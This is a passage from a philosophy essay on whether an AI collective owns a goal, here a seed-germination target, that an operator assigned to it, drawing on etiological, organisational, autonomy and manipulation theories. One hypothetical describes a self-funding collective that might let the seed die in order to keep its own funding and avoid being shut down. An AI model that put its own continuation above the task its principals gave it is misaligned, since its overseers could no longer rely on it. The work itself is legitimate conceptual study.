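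DQN's developers chose the game's score as its reward, and they could have rewarded it for losing. On Butlin's account, the trained program still has a goal, because its own learning made its moves depend on what they lead to. That goal may not be quite the one its developers wanted. An etiologist can therefore agree with a functionalist that an objective chosen by a principal can be the system's own, but they disagree about whether the system must first go through a process such as learning.

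### An objective typed into a prompt this morning

Suppose the operator typed the seed target into the lead agent's prompt this morning. Nothing in the AI collective has learned to pursue it, and no earlier version of the collective survived by pursuing it. On Dretske's view, the prompt would so far have only an assigned function. Millikan can say that it has a derived function, because the operator wrote it to have the seed looked after.

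The models inside the collective do have long histories. Butlin thinks that learning to predict the next word does not make a language model an agent, but he notes that developers sometimes train such models further by reinforcement learning. One of his examples is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give responses that people judged to be good. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a model calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next action. This training seems to supply what Butlin found missing.

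That training almost certainly had nothing to do with seed. It rewarded the model for carrying out whatever task the prompt contained. The model is therefore like a young sea otter, which is built to eat whatever its mother eats. This morning's prompt puts the model in a state whose derived function is to keep 95% of the seed able to germinate, even if no model has received such an instruction before. Butlin's account is harder to apply because he ties a system's goal to the feedback that shaped it. On his account, the model's goal might be to complete tasks in ways that get high ratings, with the seed target as a means to that.

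Any such selection or learning shaped the individual models, but the question is about the collective. Eight experienced rowers who get into a boat together for the first time are not yet an experienced crew. The lead agent may have learned to follow instructions and the workers may have learned to use databases, but nothing has yet shaped how they divide the work and pass on results.

A collective can acquire a history of its own. A developer might train the agents together and reward them only for their joint result. An operator might test several arrangements on old germination records and keep the one that does best. That arrangement has then beaten actual competitors, although the operator did the selecting. If the operator starts a copy of the winning arrangement, the copy inherits the function, since copying is one of Millikan's two routes to a function. The collective might also learn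 while it works, by recording in its shared memory what it tried and how the seed fared.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to etiological views comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He imagines that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules there form an exact physical duplicate of a living man. This "Swampman" greets the man's friends, goes home and seems to want his dinner. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if goals must come from selection or learning, he has no goals. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan and Dretske among the targets of this objection.

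Millikan considered a similar duplicate in 1989, and she accepts that its heart does not have the function of pumping and that its scratching has no purpose when it scratches an itch. She compares the duplicate with fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what the word "gold" means. Her theory is about what purposes are, as a chemist's theory is about what gold is, so an imaginary case in which we would be inclined to use the word "purpose" differently does not refute it. In the real world, nothing so complex has ever come about without a history of selection. Complex, well-adapted behaviour is therefore a reliable sign of purpose without being what purpose consists in, just as the colour of litmus paper is a sign of acidity.

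She also argues more directly that if nothing in the duplicate is *supposed* to do anything, then nothing in it can malfunction. A functionalist who wants to say that Swampman's eyesight is poor needs a standard to judge it by, and the obvious source is the history of human eyes, which Swampman does not share. Butlin agrees that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, but on his account Swampman could become one by learning.

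Millikan's reply is strongest for living things, because nobody will ever meet a Swampman. Software is a harder case for etiologists, because engineers can build something close to Butlin's supervised copy whenever they like, and it may be just as capable and complex as the system it imitates. The copy has a history, but on Butlin's account it is the wrong one. Butlin can correctly say that the consequences of the copy's moves explain those moves only indirectly, through its training examples. But a seed company choosing between the two programs would have little reason to care about this difference in history unless it affected what they did. It might, since a system that learned by imitation could behave differently in situations its examples did not cover. If so, a functionalist would count that difference too.

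### Challenges from 2026

Other critics accept that functions matter but deny that an AI system gets them from its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 paper on what determines the content of an AI system's internal states, proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

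A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to the whole, even if nobody knows about the contribution. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming those plates.

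The paper says a theory of functions in AI systems must allow that parts can malfunction and that internal states can misrepresent things, and must help explain what researchers want explained. Etiological functions meet the first two requirements. The paper faults them on the third, because researchers who study the insides of a model usually want to know how its parts contribute to the tasks people use it for now, and those tasks may differ from what training favoured.

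On this proposal, the AI collective has the function of keeping the seed alive as soon as the operator deploys it. Millikan could largely agree, since her derived functions also come from people's intentions. She would add that an operator's intention needs a function of its own, which evolution and learning supply. Butlin could reply that a function is not a goal, since people also deploy hammers, which have no goals. Deployment functions make it harder to say that the seed target is the collective's own, because a new operator could change the collective's function without changing anything inside it, just as the move to Panama changed the function of the coin tester.

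Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to applying etiological theories to language models. These theories gained credibility by explaining animals without language, whose ancestors survived because they fed and fled successfully. A language model's training selects for adequate language, and if that is all it selects for, the model's states may have functions that concern only sentences about seed, not seed itself. The objection is weaker when the feedback comes from the world. If developers reward a model only when seed from the repaired store sprouts, the model cannot earn the reward through fluent reports alone.

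### Dennett's survival robot

Dennett argues against people who think that an artefact's purposes can never be more than its maker's. They distinguish *derived intentionality*, the meaning that a map or a shopping list has because people use it in a certain way, from *original intentionality*, which human thoughts are supposed to have without getting it from anything else.

Dennett imagines that you want to see the 25th century, and that the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and compete or bargain with other people's robots. Since you will be asleep, it must make its own plans, some of which may take a century. It may plan badly, or another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you and serve some other cause.

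Believers in original intentionality say that a robot only behaves *as if* it had purposes, because its purposes all derive from its designer's. Dennett replies that humans are in the same position. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes our bodies as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve our genes. If purposes that derive from a design process are not real, then neither are ours. Dennett concludes that our purposes are both derived and real. The only underived source is natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing.

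This is a good argument against inferring that an objective is not the collective's own goal just because an operator assigned it, but it does not show that every assigned objective is a goal of its recipient. The robot monitors itself and revises its plans, so the comparison would give little support for attributing the assigned goal to an AI collective that did neither.

Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but only by learning after it was created. Dennett doubts that learning can make so much difference. He borrows the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a whistle blows when the practice session ends and the state's meaning becomes fixed. He also mentions the newly hatched cuckoo, which has learned nothing but rolls the other eggs out of the nest, behaviour that plainly has a point. Dennett asks why trial and error over the lifetime of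 a species can't give a state its meaning if trial and error within one lifetime can.

Dretske was willing to deny that any beliefs are innate. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) offers him a compromise: engineers could give a machine states that are "destined" to become representations once it starts dealing with its surroundings. In that case, the operator's prompt could install the seed target, which would become the collective's goal after the collective had begun to act on it. Millikan doesn't need the compromise, because she allows functions that come from natural selection or from a maker.

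Her more serious disagreement with Dennett is over whether history settles what a function is. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. We can interpret its eye as wrongly signaling a fly or as correctly signaling a small dark moving thing. Dennett thinks that when two such interpretations are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right. Similarly, if the seed company's laboratory has always been accurate, the company's past fits the goals of healthy seed and healthy-looking reports equally well. An etiologist can ask which goal *explains* why the company kept its procedures, but if the managers saw only the reports, the answer may be unclear.

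### The seed company and the AI collective

On Millikan's theory, the target has a derived function in both the company and the AI collective in their first spring. Neither has yet learned anything as a collective, so neither meets Dretske's or Butlin's conditions. The company's managers learned their skills in earlier jobs and the AI models were trained, but that is learning by the members rather than by the collective.

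Surviving in a competitive market is not enough to give the company the right kind of history, even if its own activities keep it going. Butlin repeats a well-known counterexample, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet the leak does not have the function of poisoning people. Millikan's theory also requires copying, and a company that merely stays in business has not copied itself. If new companies imitate the storage methods of those that survive, the *methods* have a lineage and can have functions. Even so, a market favours companies that stay solvent, so it favours those that keep seed alive only where dead seed drives customers away.

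The policies that a company keeps or drops are more promising. Butlin lists five elements of any process that can give rise to functions or goals. He does not discuss companies, but each element has a counterpart in this one. The five are an entity with features that can change (the company and its procedures), an environment, inputs (germination tests), outputs (orders and repairs), and feedback that determines which features last. For a goal, the company must also learn what its actions lead to. Suppose it buys a better dryer, which makes this year's accounts look worse. Over the next ten years, the company finds that seed from the dryer lasts longer and that it has to pay growers less often, so it keeps the dryer and buys another. Like the program that learned to go through the door, the company has come to prefer a step that earns nothing at first because of what it leads to.

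A company that only ever followed its founders' storage manual would be closer to the planner that receives its model from a programmer, and so would an AI collective that worked for one season and then shut down. But a collective that ran for ten years, kept its results in shared memory and used them to revise its drying policy would meet Butlin's conditions as well as a company that did the same. An etiologist who follows Butlin should then say that this collective has the goal of keeping the seed alive, and that a company that received its charter last week does not have it yet.

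## Views that require purposes generated or sustained from within

Some philosophers think a system has no purposes of its own, whatever its history, if success and failure make no difference to the system itself. For example, an AI collective could spend ten years learning to keep stored seeds alive and lose nothing if they all died, because it would carry on as before as long as the operator paid for the servers. Others, mostly writing about artificial agents, think a system must produce its goals rather than receive them. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

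### Intrinsic and extrinsic ends

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purposes to Aristotle and Kant. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because its maker or user gives it the job of cutting. An organism has an intrinsic purpose because it grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity. Kant thought that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. In a tree, for example, the roots and leaves feed each other.

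Defenders of the *organisational account* try to explain intrinsic purposes in terms that a natural scientist could accept. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) start from the fact that an organism's activity helps maintain the conditions the organism needs to exist. For example, the heart pumps the blood that keeps the whole body alive, including the heart. They conclude that an organism's goal is its own existence. This provides a standard of success, since an organism that fails to behave in certain ways will cease to exist.

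These views base an organism's purposes on how it works now, whereas Millikan bases them on its ancestry. By this standard, Swampman would have purposes as soon as his heart began to keep him alive.

Mossio and Bich do not attribute a purpose to every process that helps to sustain itself. A river runs into the sea, water evaporates from the sea, and rain refills the river. They exclude this cycle because it does not depend on *constraints* that it produces. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. The slope of the ground channels the river, but the water cycle does not produce the slope. The river may deepen its bed, but it would flow anyway. In a cell, enzymes channel the reactions that build other enzymes, so the constraints maintain one another. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence *closure*, and Mossio,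 Saborido and Moreno (2009) had already used it to define biological functions.

Researchers disagree about whether a candle flame maintains itself in the relevant sense. It melts and vaporises its own fuel, draws in oxygen and keeps itself hot enough to burn. Mossio and Bich accept that if it does maintain itself, it has a very simple intrinsic purpose. But a flame has no motivational states, since nothing in it encodes how things should be. So even if self-maintenance is enough for an intrinsic purpose, it is not enough for having a goal, though it might still be necessary.

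### Constitutive and behavioural autonomy

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish two senses in which researchers call a system autonomous. A system has *behavioural autonomy* if it can deal with its surroundings in a stable or flexible way, even if a designer decided what the system is and what it is for. It has *constitutive autonomy* if its own processes produce and maintain it as a distinct thing. A robot that sorts parcels all night without help has the first kind but not the second, because it would still be the same robot after sitting in a cupboard for a year, whereas a bacterium that stopped all its activity would soon fall apart.

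Froese and colleagues object that many machines trivially meet the requirements for behavioural autonomy, while constitutive autonomy applies to almost nothing except organisms. Some theorists want to call artificial and social systems autonomous too. The biologist Francisco Varela therefore proposed a broader definition in 1979, which covers any network of processes that depend on one another to keep going and together form a recognisable unit. The processes need not make physical parts, so a company might qualify.

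Theorists also disagree about whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela thought a system either produces itself the way a living cell does or it does not. The philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks systems can contribute more or less to their own persistence.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Much of what people do has little to do with staying alive, so Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the organisational account from metabolism to habits. A habit can maintain itself because repeating an action strengthens the muscles and nerve connections that support it, and because people often arrange their surroundings to suit it. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a parasite, and argue that only a web of habits that depend on one another gives an agent an identity it can preserve or lose. For example, a pianist's daily scales keep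 up her playing, her playing attracts pupils, and the pupils' fees pay for the piano.

The general goal of keeping this web going includes many narrower ones. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can get the drink in several ways. When she finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, she gives up on finding it in the house and tries a shop, then a café. If all of these failed, she would have to look for another way to achieve whatever she wanted the ginger ale for, such as feeling at ease among friends.

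Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as attractors, states that a system tends towards, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Being an attractor isn't enough to make a state a goal, because then no system could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They add that the behaviour must begin in relation to a goal and adjust, or switch methods, when something gets in the way. The agent must also move on after a success, and after a failure either try again or give up in a way that makes sense given its other goals.

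A functionalist could accept all of this, and an AI collective could satisfy it by trying one remedy after another when germination falls. The functionalist disagrees with Barandiaran and Rama about the top of the hierarchy, where they put the preservation of the agent's own web of habits.

### Goals that do nothing for their owner's survival

A sockeye salmon stops eating, swims hundreds of kilometres up a river, spawns and dies. The salmon has a goal if any fish does, but achieving that goal contributes to its death. Organisational theorists have discussed a closely related problem about reproduction. As Chen explains, sperm does not seem to help maintain the male that produces it, so the organisational account seems to imply that sperm has no function. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) reply that such traits help maintain a larger system that includes both parents and offspring.

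The reply gives spawning a function, but the system that persists is now the lineage and not the individual salmon. It also makes the account less strict about AI. If an individual can have a purpose because it helps to sustain something larger, an AI collective might have one because it helps to sustain the institute that runs it. An organisational theorist could say that the collective would then be like an organ of the institute, with a function but no goals. But it would then be hard to explain why the salmon is more than an organ of its lineage.

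Human projects raise a different problem. Suppose a retired engineer spends ten years building a cathedral out of matchsticks. The project does nothing for his survival, but Barandiaran and Rama can say that it is part of the web of habits that makes him who he is. That answer is harder to give for a nun who wants to leave her convent after thirty years, since her daily habits all support staying and most of them will disappear when she goes. One could reply that some deeper part of her identity requires her to leave, but if every possible goal counts as preserving the web, the requirement excludes no goals.

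The salmon and the nun suggest that an agent can have a goal that does not help to maintain it. Self-maintenance more plausibly explains why things can go well or badly *for* an agent. The seed's death would be bad for the breeders who need it. Even if it would not be bad for the AI collective, the collective could still be in a motivational state aimed at preventing it.

### Agents that generate their own goals

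The computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, do not require a system to maintain itself. They ask where its goals come from. They also use the word "agent" much more broadly than List and Pettit do:

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A set of attributes and a set of possible actions | A cup on a desk |
| Agent | An object together with a set of goals | The same cup while someone is keeping coffee in it |
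| Autonomous agent | An agent together with a set of motivations | A robot that decides when to fit tyres and when to recharge |

A *goal* is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. A *motivation* is a desire or preference that can lead a system to generate or adopt goals and affects how it pursues them. Greed, for example, might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

For Luck and d'Inverno, a cup becomes an agent when someone gives it the goal of storing coffee. If a colleague is already using it as a paperweight, it is her agent until someone takes it away and fills it. They say that the cup does not possess the goal and only satisfies it, so being an agent in their sense is no evidence of being in a motivational state.

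Their robot works on a car production line. Its motivations are achievement, which they define in terms of fitting tyres, hunger, which concerns its power supply, and self-preservation, which concerns the risk of breakdown. It usually generates the goal of fitting the next tyre, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power is low and the goal of pausing when it is close to overheating.

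The robot chooses from a store of goals that it knows about. Let *M* be its motivations in their present condition, *C* its current goals, and *V* the effect that achieving some new goals would have on its motivations. The robot adopts a set of goals *G* if no other set would have a greater effect:

*V*(*M*, *C*, *G*) ≥ *V*(*M*, *C*, *G′*) for every *G′*

Suppose that when a robot's battery is full, fitting a tyre scores 8 and recharging scores 1. When the battery is nearly flat, fitting a tyre scores 3 and recharging scores 9, so the robot recharges. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment.

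But somebody decided that achievement would mean fitting tyres, so the designers are now choosing the robot's motivations instead of its goals. An operator could do the same with the AI collective by telling it to value crop diversity and avoid waste, and leaving it to arrive at the 95% target itself. The collective might then lower the target for a crop that another genebank had safely duplicated. It would still be subject to outside influence, but people are in a similar position, since nobody chooses to feel hunger.

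An autonomous agent, as Luck and d'Inverno define it, can also adopt an assigned objective as its goal. It will do so if the objective serves its motivations, so others may have to negotiate with it or persuade it.

### Popa's argument that AI goals are human goals

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies the question to machines that learn. She imagines software that monitors a user's mental health and, when it is uncertain, overestimates the risk of self-harm. We can't fully explain this by describing how the software works, she argues, because it makes sense only in light of the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help. Her argument is roughly as follows:

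1. A highly autonomous AI system pursues goals.
2. People set its main goals when they design and train it.
3. Any goals that it sets for itself are sub-goals that serve those main goals.
4. So the goals belong to the people and not to the system.

Popa still thinks the system can have "minimal agency", which requires only that it is distinct from its environment and acts there on its own, in line with a goal or norm. She holds that only more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue their own goals.

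The first three steps are about where the goals originated. If "belong to" in the conclusion also means "originated with", the conclusion follows, but the software might still have the goals. If it means that only the people have the relevant motivational states, the conclusion does not follow. The violinist whose mother chose her instrument still has the goal of playing well. Popa's main concern is who should answer for what an AI system does, and the source of a goal may matter more to that question.

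Popa also disagrees with the organisational theorists about synthetic organisms, whose behaviour she holds would be explained by the goals of the research project. Suppose chemists build a bacterium that is molecule-for-molecule identical to a natural one, and it swims towards sugar. Mossio and Bich would find the same closure in both bacteria, and so the same intrinsic purpose. A designed system can therefore have a purpose from within, if "within" refers to what keeps the system going now.

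### The Aristotelian account of artefacts

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts to reach a conclusion like Popa's. A natural thing has a source of change within itself, so an acorn grows into an oak. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it collapses, somebody else has to rebuild it. Fourie argues that AI systems are artefacts in this sense, however complex their inner workings, and that their ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them.

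Fourie also uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, which is what must be true for an end to be achieved. Building a house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Similarly, if an AI system has to pursue an end for a long time where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, even though nobody told it to.

An imposed end can shape a system's behaviour in ways its designers never intended, as a functionalist would expect if the system had the end as its goal. Fourie says we should read talk of an AI system "pursuing" an objective as a functional description. For a functionalist, the truth of such a description can be enough for the system to have the goal. Fourie's account supports the claim that the goal has an outside source, but showing that the system lacks the goal would require the further premise that an artefact can have only goals that arise from its own nature.

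Nahas argues for something close to that premise. In his view, a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and agents are systems that pursue a way of life. The seed target did originate in agents, because the founders and the operator are people. But Nahas could argue that the AI collective does not have the target, because the collective has no way of life. This objection concerns the kind of thing the collective is, so it would apply even if the collective had thought of the target itself.

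### An AI collective that pays for its own computing

Suppose the operator builds the seed collective to support itself. Plant breeders pay it for samples, and the money goes into an account that pays for its servers and models. The lead agent watches the balance, uses fewer workers when money is short and looks for new customers. If the money runs out, the hosting company shuts the collective down. Dead seed therefore threatens the collective, because breeders won't pay for it.

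Mossio and Bich would ask which of its constraints the collective produces. It does not build the servers or train the models, just as the river does not produce its slope. But they require a system to generate only some of its constraints, and the collective might write its own procedures and replace agents that stop working. Bich has also proposed that biological goals depend on a system's control of its own dynamics. The collective exercises a crude form of this control when it cuts its workforce to save money.

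Even so, organisational theorists would probably resist. Virenque and Mossio (2023) say in *What is Agency?* that in living beings, unlike machines, the whole and its parts determine each other. Mossio and Bich expect any non-living system with closure to be complex enough to border on the biological. If Bickhard is right that self-maintenance comes in degrees, the self-funding collective may have a little of it. The operator's role in designing the collective to fund itself should not matter to a theory about present organisation.

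But self-maintenance would give the collective the purpose of staying funded, with live seed as a means to that. Hypothetical necessity suggests the reverse, that the collective seeks money because it can't look after seed for decades without it. One could find out which is right by making the two goals conflict. If the freezers were failing, the collective might be able to save the seed only by spending all its money on moving the seed to a public genebank and then shutting down. Or it could let the seed die and survive by selling advice to breeders. A collective that moved the seed would resemble the salmon. It would be strange to treat its giving up its own existence for the seed as evidence that it didn't have the goal of keeping the seed alive.

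### How the seed company and the AI collective compare

In the original example, the operator pays for the AI collective and can close it at any time, however well the seed is doing, so on the organisational account the collective has no purpose of its own. The company is a better candidate for having one. Its sales pay its staff, and the staff maintain the stores, train their replacements and win the next sales. Mossio and Bich do not discuss companies, but their doubts about closure outside biology concern systems with no living things among their constraints, whereas a company's constraints include its employees.

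However, the company's intrinsic purpose would be to stay in business, which is not what the founders wrote in its charter. The seed target would matter to the company itself only to the extent that missing it put the company at risk. If customers cared only about a certificate on the wall, the company could stay in business for years even if its seed was dead.

In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, by contrast, the company is autonomous if its directors weigh the target against broader motivations, such as profit or a good reputation. An AI collective that weighed the target in the same way would also be autonomous, whoever had supplied its motivations, but one that only took the target as given would not.

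By Popa's reasoning, the AI collective's target belongs to the operator. If the same reasoning applied to companies, which she does not discuss in these terms, a company's target would belong to its founders. Suppose the founders died fifty years ago, and last week the company ordered fresh seed because germination had fallen to 93%. The founders' wishes explain how the target got into the charter, but to explain last week's order we need a goal that somebody or something still has, and the founders no longer have any. The same problem would arise if an operator died while the AI collective was still running.

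## Ownership views, manipulation and responsibility for assigned goals

The AI collective might have the seed target without owning it, just as a smoker who is trying to quit has a craving he disowns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), governing oneself takes both competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity. Authenticity means that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense her own. Ownership views are attempts to explain what makes them her own.

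On a *structural* account, whether an agent owns a goal depends on how the goal fits with her other attitudes now. On a *historical* account, it also depends on how she came to have the goal. A historical account can therefore give reason to doubt that an agent owns an assigned objective, even if she would own it on a structural account.

### Frankfurt and Dworkin on endorsement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this second want a *second-order volition*. In his 1971 paper, as quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he says the addict can meaningfully describe his craving as "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a *wanton*, who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which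 one moves him.

Frankfurt holds that a person who identifies with a desire owns it, wherever it came from. If someone is wholeheartedly behind his desire, Frankfurt writes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). He adds that the desire must be fairly well integrated with the rest of the person's mind.

The AI collective could meet these conditions. Suppose every few months the lead agent compares the seed target with other things the collective cares about, such as the number of varieties it holds, and concludes that the target should keep guiding its work. The workers' testing and buying then follow from that conclusion. On Frankfurt's account, the collective would own the target even though an operator entered it.

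The lead agent would not make the target the collective's own just by writing "our target is 95%". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "identifying" with a desire can mean merely acknowledging it, which people can do with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, the test may be too strict. A man may dislike his impatience, yet it is authentically his, and other people rightly hold him responsible for it.

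A worse problem is that someone else might produce the approval. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023) discusses the philosopher Chomanski's example of programmers who build artificial servants that find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. A servant asked to reflect on its life would approve of serving. An operator could similarly prompt the lead agent to conclude, at every review, that the target is a good one. One could require the servant to approve of its approval, but the programmers could have arranged that too, and the same applies to every higher level of approval.

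Many philosophers respond by adding a condition on how the approval came about. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, requires a person to identify with what motivates him, and the process of identification to meet certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, explains that other influences must not make the process alien to the person. Dworkin is often paired with Frankfurt, but *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups him with historical theorists because of the procedural condition. He could accept a target from the operator as the collective's own if the collective reviewed it freely, but not if the operator dictated the result of the review.

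### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that no purely structural account can work. His best-known argument is a story from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*.

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful thought, values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase all her competing values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. If she reflects on her new life, she fully approves of it, and she would always reach the same conclusions as Ann.

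Ann and Beth are now alike in every psychological respect that matters to a structural account. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, the difference must lie in their histories.

Frankfurt would accept that the new Beth is responsible for what she does. Gudmunsen calls this a *hard-line* reply and Mele's, which denies that Beth is autonomous, a *soft-line* one. Many readers find the hard-line reply difficult to believe, but its defenders rightly point out that everyone's values come from somewhere and nobody chose the circumstances that formed her. A historical theorist therefore has to say which histories undermine autonomy.

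### Unsheddable pro-attitudes

Mele's 1995 answer uses the idea of a *pro-attitude*, an attitude in favour of something, such as a desire, value or preference. A person sheds a pro-attitude by getting rid of it or weakening it significantly. A pro-attitude is *practically unsheddable* for a person if her psychological makeup prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions that would let her shed it.

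Suppose a man likes gambling but could move to a town without a casino, take up cycling and hardly think about gambling after a year. His liking for gambling is sheddable, even though he can't stop liking it at once. Another man's wish for his daughter to be safe is practically unsheddable, because even though a pill might remove it, he could never bring himself to take the pill or do anything else that would make him care less.

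Mele holds that an agent does not authentically possess a pro-attitude during a period if something compels her to have it and she did not arrange this herself. A pro-attitude is compelled only if the agent cannot shed it. The second condition allows for cases like a recovering gambler who pays a hypnotist to give him a permanent distaste for casinos. He can't shed the distaste, but he arranged to have it.

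Beth already had values for the brainwashers to override. Mele also considers a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable pro-attitudes and reasons for identifying with them. The devil has not bypassed the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent had no such control before it existed. Mele still thinks we can reasonably view these pro-attitudes as compelled, and he calls them "innate".

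### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) apply Mele's account to machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Mäkelä argued in 2007 that human groups depend too heavily on their members to be responsible in their own right. That argument does not apply straightforwardly to robots, because at some point they act without continuous human control.

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name some capacity that robots lack, such as the capacity to suffer or to reflect on their own desires. Roboticists can then promise to build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by granting, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day build robots with every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection. They argue that these robots might still not be responsible, because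 of how they got their capacities and values:

1. A robot does nothing, and learns nothing, unless somebody first gives it an objective.
2. The robot cannot shed this objective, and did not arrange to have it.
3. So the objective is a compelled pro-attitude, which the robot does not authentically possess.
4. A robot is not fully responsible for actions that are rooted in such a pro-attitude.

Their example of an objective is the reward function in reinforcement learning, which determines how much reward the robot receives. They consider the objection that a learning robot can develop attitudes that surprise even its designers. They answer that learning makes no difference, because the robot needs some motivation to learn in the first place. The reward function supplies that motivation, and so guides everything the robot later comes to want.

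Hakli and Mäkelä's contrasting example is a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could shed the values it was given, as he did.

Their argument would apply to the seed collective if the operator's target, or some deeper objective its models acquired in training, is something the collective cannot give up.

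### Whether a supplied objective has to be unsheddable

The first premise is plausible, because a system with no motivation would have no reason to acquire one. But the second premise does not follow from it. A library may always have at least one book out on loan without any one book always being out. Similarly, an agent may always need some pro-attitude without having one that it can never lose. It could use its second objective to criticise and drop its first, and later use a third to drop the second.

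Mele describes an agent of roughly this kind. Athena is created by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, so like Swampman she has no past. Unlike the devil's creature, she has a robust ability to shed each of her pro-attitudes. Mele does not claim that Athena is possible, but he thinks that if she is, nothing about her origin prevents her from autonomously possessing her initial values. On his account, then, a value is not inauthentic merely because it was supplied to the agent.

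Whether the seed collective can shed its target depends on how it works. If its software stops it from changing the task specification file, and its lead agent never questions what is in that file, the collective cannot bring about conditions in which it would give up the target. Suppose instead that the lead agent is allowed to edit the file, discovers that growing fresh seed so often is mixing varieties that farmers want to keep separate, and replaces the 95% target with a lower one. This collective could shed the original target, so Mele's condition does not count against its having owned that target.

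Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the second collective lowered the target only because it cared about farmers, or about doing its job well, and that somebody supplied that motive too. The question then becomes whether the collective can shed this deeper objective. It may well be unable to, but somebody would have to examine the system to show this.

The reward function is also a weak example of a deeper objective. It shapes a program during training, but the finished program may contain no representation of it. A program rewarded for collecting coins may end up disposed to collect coins, round objects, or anything yellow. Hakli and Mäkelä say that we can view the reward function as a pro-attitude if we take Dennett's intentional stance. But the pro-attitude that best predicts the trained program's behaviour might differ from the reward function its developers wrote, and it might be easier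 or harder to shed.

### Creating a value and overriding one

Beth's case seems so clear partly because the dean's brainwashers destroyed values she had spent years refining. Nobody destroyed any such values when the operator first started the seed collective.

Mele's more recent work makes this difference important. In his 2025 paper he defends a condition under which an agent is not responsible for an action. It applies when all of the following are true:

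- For years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- The agent was morally responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators recently transformed his values, without his consent and through no fault of his, so that the action now appeals to him.
- As a result, he either cannot bring himself to do otherwise or could do so only because of values that the manipulators gave him.

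A new robot has no earlier values, so the condition does not apply to it. That does not make the robot responsible, because Mele offers the condition as only one way to lack responsibility. He says he is agnostic about "instant agents", who come into existence fully formed. Hakli and Mäkelä can still appeal to his 1995 remarks about the devil's creature, but Beth's case supports them less than it first appears to.

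Mele does extend his doubts to some agents outside the condition. In one example, Mike is a badly behaved little boy. While he sleeps, manipulators replace his values with those of a much nicer child, and in the morning he is kind to a playmate. Mike is too young to have been responsible for his old values, but Mele is strongly inclined to deny that Mike is responsible for the kind act. His new values are very different from his old ones, and without the new values he would have had no chance of being kind.

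An AI collective could be in Mike's position. Suppose it has spent five years collecting wild relatives of wheat, and its shared memory contains many of its own rules for deciding which plants are worth saving. The operator then deletes the rules and installs the seed target. A historical theorist has a stronger reason to deny that this collective owns the target than to deny that a new collective does, even though an operator assigned it in both cases.

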